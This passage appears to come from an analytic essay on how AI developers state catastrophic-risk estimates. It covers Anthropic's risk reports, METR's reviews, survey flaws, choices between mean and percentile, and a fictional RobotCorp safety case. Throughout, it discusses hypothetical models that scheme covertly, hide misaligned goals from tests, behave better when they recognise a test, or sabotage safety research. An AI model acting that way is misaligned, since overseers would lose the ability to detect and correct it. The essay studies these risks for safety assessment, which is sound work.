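Reader C's result is more than 300 times Reader A's. Mowshowitz, who went through the report claim by claim, doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" risk are strictly defined, and calls the verdict "kind of vibey".

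The word "low" is also used both for single factors and for the total risk. A 10% chance may reasonably be called low for one factor among several, since the other factors will reduce it further, but it would be alarming as the total risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic rates engineered risk as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than engineered risk, which is part of it. Mowshowitz therefore points out that this one claim sets the overall rating at "low" or above, however small the covered risk is. Anthropic may mean a smaller quantity by "low" there than it does for a single factor, but readers can't check.

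Mowshowitz calls the factoring an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. This holds only if the unmitigated share is weighted by harm. Suppose misalignment would take one of two equally likely forms. One would do 1 unit of harm, and safeguards would leave 10% of it. The other would do 9 units, and safeguards would leave 90%. The average harm is 5 units and the unweighted average share is 50%, so multiplying them gives 2.5 units of unmitigated harm. The correct average is 4.1 units, because the safeguards do worst where the harm is greatest. An analyst who rates harm and mitigation separately, in words, can easily miss this link.

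Words are also hard to combine when several arguments support one claim. Anthropic offers four reasons to think that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- experience with its earlier models makes it "unlikely"
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned make it "somewhat unlikely"
- the way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it "somewhat unlikely"
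- the results of its alignment tests make it "unlikely"

Suppose someone starts at even odds and hears only one of the four arguments. An "unlikely" argument would bring their probability down to 20%, and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the four arguments are independent, their odds multiply, and together they bring the probability down to 1.8%. If they all rest on the same assumption, together they may lower it little further than the strongest argument does alone, to about 20%. "Very unlikely" is a fair summary of 1.8% but not of 20%.

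### One premise behind several claims

The arguments share an assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. It bases this on tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

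Several factors in the formula depend on this claim, though it isn't a factor itself. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment and treats that as evidence that there is little of it. This inference holds only if the models couldn't have hidden their misalignment.

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on this premise. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is severely misaligned. Tests would reveal the misalignment 95% of the time if the model can't hide it, and 10% of the time if it can. When the tests find nothing, the probability of misalignment falls to 0.55% if the model certainly can't hide it, but only to 9.1% if it certainly can. With a 10% chance that the model can hide it, the probability is 1.5%, nearly three times the figure for a model that certainly can't.

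The same doubt also affects the mitigation factor. If a misaligned model has passed the tests, there is a two in three chance that it can hide, because the tests would have caught most of those that couldn't. Suppose overseers would prevent 90% of the harm from a model that can't hide and 10% of the harm from one that can. They would leave 18% of the harm if the chance that the model can hide were still 10%, but they would leave 63% if it were two in three. Multiplying 1.5% by 18% instead of 63% would therefore understate the risk by a factor of 3.5.

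Mowshowitz rejects the claim that Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. He argues that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to notice it.

Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes. It says that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about these capabilities were false. The formula can't represent this dependence because it has no term for the shared premise, but an analyst could add one, as for any other cause that links several inputs.

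### A higher rating without a higher estimate

Anthropic rated the risk as low because it had become less certain, although its claims still implied that the covered risk was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents affected the rating, but not through the formula, which, as Mowshowitz notes, doesn't deal directly with cyberattacks.

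Raising a rating for this reason makes sense because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, an overall risk estimate has to include the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument is sound and 10% when it is flawed, lowering confidence in the argument from 99% to 90% raises the overall risk from about 0.2% to about 1.1%.

But readers can't tell from one word which part has changed. "Low" might mean that Anthropic's models have become more dangerous or that the company understands them less well than it thought. These call for different responses, because better evidence could resolve the second without any change to the models. Readers could distinguish them if the report gave two figures, one for the risk the argument implies and one for confidence in the argument.

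The quality of a published argument can also change a reader's estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk is low after reading the report, because he assumed it contained Anthropic's best arguments and had expected stronger ones. He agrees that there is too much uncertainty to call the risk "very low", and would himself lean towards "medium".

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

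METR, the independent organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Of the 15 claims it graded, it agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, though it found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight.

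METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue would have made METR disagree with that conclusion, and it found none. The scale has no grade for several significant issues that together undermine the conclusion. This gap matters most if the conclusion needs every claim to hold, but some of Anthropic's claims are alternative defences. For example, a model without dangerous goals is safe even if it could carry out a complicated plan.

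METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The August report's premise about covert capabilities is close to this claim, so much of the later argument depends on what was the weakest point in February.

METR had two main objections to the evidence. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in the alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, a possibility Anthropic had not analysed in depth. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, since it relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few predictions that a test could have proved wrong. A smaller complaint was that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion. Readers therefore can't tell which test results would have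 changed the rating.

An error in one test can affect trust in the others. Anthropic told METR privately that one of Anthropic's own experiments had methodological problems, and that the published result probably overstated a worrying ability in Opus 4.6. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems.

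### What weeks of public use can show

METR said it was more confident in its verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

The absence of a catastrophe is almost no direct evidence that a model is safe. Even if a model had a 10% annual risk of causing one, there would be about a 99% chance of none in six weeks. Slow sabotage of safety research might also cause damage much later, and inside Anthropic, where the public wouldn't see it.

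The indirect evidence from public use is better. Within a few weeks, many users give a model far more varied tasks than testers can, and many of them would publicise an unexpected ability or a serious incident short of catastrophe. If Opus 4.6 were much more capable than Anthropic's tests suggested, someone would probably have noticed. This evidence supports the claim about ability more than the claim about hidden goals, because a model that can hide its goals from testers might also hide them from users.

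Evidence from after a model's release also comes too late to inform the decision to release it. If a reviewer agrees with a rating partly because of what happened after release, that agreement does not show that the developer had enough evidence beforehand.

### A survey with no answer below 50%

METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, on the danger that AI models automate research and development (R&D). Rapid automated progress could upset the balance of power between countries, for example. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating R&D as very low, reasoning that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

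METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the evidence was inadequate to support the rating. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was practically zero.

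A 40% chance of replacing researchers implies a smaller chance of catastrophe, since much else would have to go wrong. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of following, the risk would be 0.4%, which some people might call very low. But Anthropic's argument relied on the model being unable to replace researchers, and the survey couldn't establish that with the confidence required.

METR found other weaknesses in the survey:

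- **Selective follow-up.** Five of the 16 people first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them, and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. Checking only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in one direction and not the other.
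- **Framing.** The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **Calibration.** METR's own trials with software developers made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.
- **Size.** Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to 17% of the whole staff could disagree, at 95% confidence.

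METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely. Progress could become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, so excluding full automation is not enough to rule out the risk.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Reporting only that METR agreed with the rating would leave out that METR had to supply much of the support itself.

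METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. These changes would show whether the staff believed what the rating implied, though they wouldn't make the staff better judges of the model.

### Reviewing the August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the misalignment rating. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low, the same combination as in February.

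Anthropic gave METR much more access for its November review of the R&D section, sharing a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic believed AI was speeding up its research by less than that.

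The terms of a review affect how much weight the reviewer's agreement deserves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication for both the February R&D report and the August misalignment section. If a company could quietly block unfavourable reviews, the published ones would tend to be favourable whatever the reviewers found. Anthropic made no redactions in either case, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. During the R&D review, METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. In the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

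### Words or numbers?

Numbers would make these judgements easier to compare. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" and Anthropic says "low", but without definitions they could have the same probability in mind, or probabilities a hundredfold apart. The difficulty grows when a review covers several companies, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does. It is a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and "low" would be of little use for comparing them unless it meant the same at all four.

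Analysts can also check a numerical estimate against a limit, as in aviation, and recalculate it when one of its parts changes. Anthropic already publishes some of the necessary measurements. According to Mowshowitz, a second stage of its monitoring reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had found. An analyst could lower a numerical catch rate to account for those misses, but could not make the same update to a phrase like "likely to be mitigated".

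The argument for stating the risk in words is that nobody has enough evidence to justify a number. Anthropic describes the probabilities of harm from automated R&D as difficult to assess, and says that its staff have no consensus on them. A figure such as 0.3% could look measured in a way that a word doesn't, and people could quote it without its caveats. The invented company's 9.5%, for example, would be misleading on its own, because its 90% range runs from 0.9% to 69%.

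This is a good argument against publishing a single number, but a weaker one against publishing any numbers. If the staff disagree, a company can publish the range of their estimates, which gives readers more information than one word chosen on behalf of everyone. A word also leaves readers uncertain, and those who have to make a decision will each supply their own number.

Numerical thresholds don't settle every dispute either. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a doubling, but METR and Anthropic can still differ on whether the models have crossed it, because nobody knows exactly how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic also measures the share of difficult past research problems that a model can diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That comparison is easy to check, but it concerns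 ability, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe from ability still takes judgement.

A company can also change a threshold, as Anthropic did when it revised the wording of two in the August report. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading AI company will redefine the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but thinks changing them should be much harder, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold.

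One compromise is to keep the words and define them. For example, "very low" could mean below 0.1%, "low" 0.1% to 1%, "medium" 1% to 10%, and "high" above 10%. Readers A, B and C would then understand each rating the same way, and a reviewer could dispute a rating precisely. The invented company would still have to state whether its rating describes its best guess (9.5%, "medium"), its average risk (18%, "high") or its 90% range, which runs from "low" to "high".

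## Should the average, an upper bound or the worst case guide the decision?

The invented company's risk is 9.5%, 18%, 69% or nearly 100%, depending on how it summarises the same uncertain inputs.

| Summary | Figure | Meaning | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.5% | The true risk is equally likely to be above or below this | Describing a best guess |
| Mean | 18% | The probability of catastrophe once uncertainty about the inputs is included | Weighing benefits against expected harm |
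| 95th percentile | 69% | There is a 5% chance that the true risk is higher | Decisions where wrongly approving is much worse than wrongly refusing |
| Worst case | Nearly 100% | The risk if every input is at the bad end of its range | Quick screening |

The median is the easiest to calculate, because it comes from multiplying the best guesses, but it is a poor basis for a decision. If there were a 51% chance that an agent was harmless and a 49% chance that it was certain to cause a catastrophe, the median risk would be zero.

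The worst case is useful mainly when it is low. If a deployment would meet its limit even with every input at the bad end of its range, the company doesn't need to argue about distributions. The company learns very little from a worst case that exceeds the limit, as it does here.

### The case for the mean

Comparing a deployment's benefits with its dangers requires the expected harm, which is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. The mean is the correct probability to use. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different agent, and their true risks vary in the same way as the simulated ones. About 180 of the deployments would end in catastrophe, but a regulator who used the median would expect only 95.

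The mean already allows for bad possibilities, because it weights each one by its probability. The true risk is below the mean in about two-thirds of the simulated cases, so the company's risk is probably lower than 18%.

US nuclear regulation uses the mean too. Regulatory Guide 1.174 compares mean values from a plant's risk analysis with numerical guidelines. However, nuclear analysts have long records of how often components fail, while an AI company may have to guess the attempt rate.

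The mean depends heavily on the highest-risk cases, which are the least certain part of the distribution, and on correlations between the inputs, which don't affect the median.

For a very low and very uncertain risk, the mean can be higher than the 95th percentile. Suppose an analyst's best guess is one in a billion, with a 5% chance that the true risk is more than 500 times higher and a 5% chance that it is more than 500 times lower. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the 95th percentile is 1 in 2 million, but the mean is about 1 in 800,000. A regulator who switched from the mean to the 95th percentile to be cautious would make the rule more lenient here.

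### The case for an upper bound

One argument for using an upper bound is that some harm is irreversible. A company that wrongly delays a deployment can start it later, but it can't undo a catastrophe.

Part of this argument works with averages as well. Suppose the deployment would bring benefits worth 25 units and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Deploying now has an expected harm of 18 units, so the company gains about 7 on average. If it could first find out the true risk, it would deploy only if that risk was below 25%, and there is a 76% chance that it is. Its average gain would then be about 13 units, 6 more than from deploying now, so testing first is worthwhile if the delay loses it less than that. Real tests would give the company less information, so the advantage would be smaller.

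If the harm is so great that no ordinary benefit could justify an 18% chance of it, the analyst can enter a loss much larger than 100. Raising the probability to 69% as well would count the severity twice.

A stronger argument is that developers often estimate the risk of their own products. Someone who wants a deployment to go ahead can choose slightly favourable inputs without saying anything clearly false. If the invented company divided each of its five best guesses by 1.5, the risk would fall from 9.5% to 1.3%. Each input is uncertain by a factor of 3, so none of the new values would look unreasonable.

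The 95th percentile based on the favourable inputs would be 14%, which is still above the original best guess. An upper bound therefore gives some protection against optimistic best guesses. But the developer could also claim that its inputs are uncertain only by a factor of 1.5, which would lower the 95th percentile to 3.2%. The protection works only if someone other than the developer checks the ranges as well as the best guesses.

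### How caution compounds

Instead of finding the 95th percentile of the final result, an analyst may set each input at its own 95th percentile and multiply them. This sounds equally cautious but is far more so. With independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs, the results are:

| Number of inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
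| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 99.99999th | 1 in 10 million |

The reason is that independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the total margin added for caution grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the spread of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Setting each of five inputs at its 95th percentile therefore puts the result √5 × 1.645, or about 3.7, standard deviations above the median, while the result's own 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above it.

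The company can reach the 95th percentile of the result by setting each input at only about its 77th percentile, or 1.6 times its best guess. Even doubling each best guess "to be safe" multiplies the expected count by 32 and gives a risk of 96%.

This depends on the inputs being independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, five inputs at their 95th percentiles give a result at about the 98th percentile. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the result is at the 95th percentile. An analyst who suspects strong correlations therefore has some reason to set several inputs high, though including the correlations in the model would be clearer.

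Hidden caution can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the company could instead use an older agent, with a best guess of 0.4 for the expected count and each input known to within 10%:

| Agent | Mean risk | Risk with each input at its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| New, poorly measured | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| Old, well measured | 33% | 47% |

The old agent looks safer on the cautious figures, even though its average probability of catastrophe is nearly twice as high. A manager who sees only the final column can't tell how much of each figure is risk and how much is caution. She could make the same mistake when choosing safeguards, by spending most of the budget on whichever risk has the most uncertain inputs.

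Cautious inputs are good for screening, because a safety limit requires only a yes or no and an overestimate can't make an unsafe deployment pass. However, they don't help a company choose between two agents that both fail. They are less convincing as a way to make up for routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out, because the amount of caution depends on how many inputs the formula has, which is unrelated to how many routes are missing. Adding an explicit allowance for unknown routes, and choosing a cautious percentile only at the end, would let readers see both decisions.

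### The dispute over a 1.6% estimate

The choice of average can also determine an essay's headline estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a contest by the Future Fund, put the risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The fund, a philanthropic organization, had a central estimate of 15% and had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its direction.

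The essay adapted a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, safe AI must be harder to build than unsafe AI that still looks attractive, and the AI must gain enough power to permanently disempower nearly everyone. The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

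The essay then allowed for disagreement among respondents by running 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results are skewed because a high answer for one step can't make up for a very low answer for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result.

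The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the analyst converts the probability p from each of the n simulations into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. If risks of 0.1% and 50% are equally likely, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%, while the ordinary average gives 25%.

Critics objected that the ordinary average is the right probability for betting. In the example with two possible risks, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $25 on average, so anyone who sold it for $3 would expect to lose $22. In the essay's own results, the 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability (5% × 50%), so that probability can't be 1.6%.

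The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine the opinions of forecasters who have each considered the whole question, and it has done well in some comparisons with the ordinary average. But if the 5,000 results represent possible values of the true risk, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary average, about 9.6%.

Another objection is that randomly mixing the answers breaks up each respondent's overall view, as it did for the two experts who disagreed about all five of the invented company's inputs. The same survey gives four different figures, depending on how the analyst combines the answers:

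| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right about everything should use 17.3%. Mixing makes more sense if errors at different steps are unrelated. Either way, the ordinary average is well above the 3% the Future Fund mentioned.

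Critics also argued that a long chain of conditions makes the risk look too low. People may hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, even for steps they consider almost certain. If six steps each have a 97% chance, the risk is 83%, but respondents who say 85% for each step would put it at 38%.

The same hesitation can push the result the other way. Suppose a model lists six things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, each with a 97% chance. The risk is 17%, but if hesitant respondents say 85% instead, it rises to 62%. So the structure of the model can determine whether cautious answers produce a low risk estimate or a high one.

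The author acknowledges that the result depends on the structure and tested one change, merging the six steps into four. This made very low results less common but hardly changed the geometric mean of the odds. The merged version still required every step to happen, so it didn't test the main objection.

Despite these problems, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is right that an average hides useful information. It puts more weight on the distribution than on the 1.6%, and its recommendation to spend more to find out whether the true risk is high or low doesn't depend on the geometric mean.

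### Dividing a limit between risks

A limit on the total risk has to cover every cause of harm, so a company needs to decide how much of the limit each cause may use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) do this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to help write the robots' software. Its draft safety case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million, over the lifetime of the products the agent helped create.

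| Source of harm | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 10,000** |

Scheming here means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions. The safety case assigns each possible harm to exactly one branch, based on the dominant cause if there are several, so that the company can add up the shares. Overlap between branches would matter little, since the probability of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Failing to assign a harm to any branch would be more serious, because the total would leave it out.

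The draft then divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the agent's direct actions on company systems, such as finance. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet set shares for these two routes, but their claim about the code already uses the full 1 in 40,000. If the other route had the same risk, the total would be 1 in 8,000, above the limit. The safety case is an unfinished trial of a method, and a later version could correct this. The example still shows why an analyst should add up the shares again whenever someone adds a branch.

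Equal shares are simple but not necessarily efficient. If the company can easily prevent mistakes but finds scheming hard to rule out, it could allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 from mistakes and 1 in 25,000 from scheming without changing the total.

A regulator faces the same problem on a larger scale. A limit that seems strict for one company may not be strict for an industry. If 1,000 companies each took the full 1 in 10,000 risk they were allowed, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable harm in three months would be 9.5%.

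### Which figure has to meet the limit?

The two branches without malice could pass or fail depending on which summary is used. Suppose RobotCorp's best guess for the risk from mistakes is 1 in 200,000, with the same relative uncertainty as the invented company's expected count. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance the agent is a schemer, and that the risk from scheming is 1 in 1,000 if it is and zero if it isn't.

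| Branch | Limit | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 66,000 (passes) | 1 in 17,000 (fails) |
| Scheming | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 25,000 (fails) | Zero (passes) |
| Both | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 18,000 (fails) | 1 in 6,300 (fails) |

The chance that the agent is a schemer is below 5%, so the 95th percentile for scheming is zero. Anyone who based the decision on that percentile would ignore the danger of scheming.

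The two means in the table add up to the combined mean for both branches, but the combined 95th percentile is almost three times the sum of the separate percentiles. In other cases, adding the percentiles gives a total that is too high, for the same reason that caution compounds across inputs. A company can therefore divide a limit on the mean between teams and add up their results, but it has to calculate a percentile for the whole deployment.

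For the invented company, the choice of summary determines how much safer the deployment would have to become. If a regulator set a limit of 1%, and the relative uncertainty in the inputs stayed the same, the requirements would be:

| Figure that must be at most 1% | Highest best guess allowed | Cut needed in the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 10 times |
| Mean | 0.34% | 29 times |
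| 95th percentile | 0.09% | 116 times |
| Worst case | 0.004% | 2,400 times |

Better measurements would make some of these rules easier to satisfy. If the company narrowed the uncertainty in each input from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, the limit on its best guess would rise to 0.65% under the mean rule and 0.21% under the 95th percentile rule. The limit would stay at 1% under the median rule, so that rule gives the company no reason to reduce its uncertainty.

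The mean seems the best main rule, because it limits both expected harm and the chance that the true risk is very high. If the mean is 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that the true risk is 20% or higher. A 95th percentile of 1% means only that we are 95% confident the risk is no higher than 1%, and the mean could still be almost 6%. A regulator that doesn't trust a developer's inputs could have outsiders set them, or limit the 95th percentile as well as the mean.

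RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and no assessment of confidence, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open weakness. A safety case should also state whether its limit applies to the mean, the median or another summary, preferably before anyone calculates the result. If the limit were 15%, the invented company's median would fall within it but its mean would exceed it.
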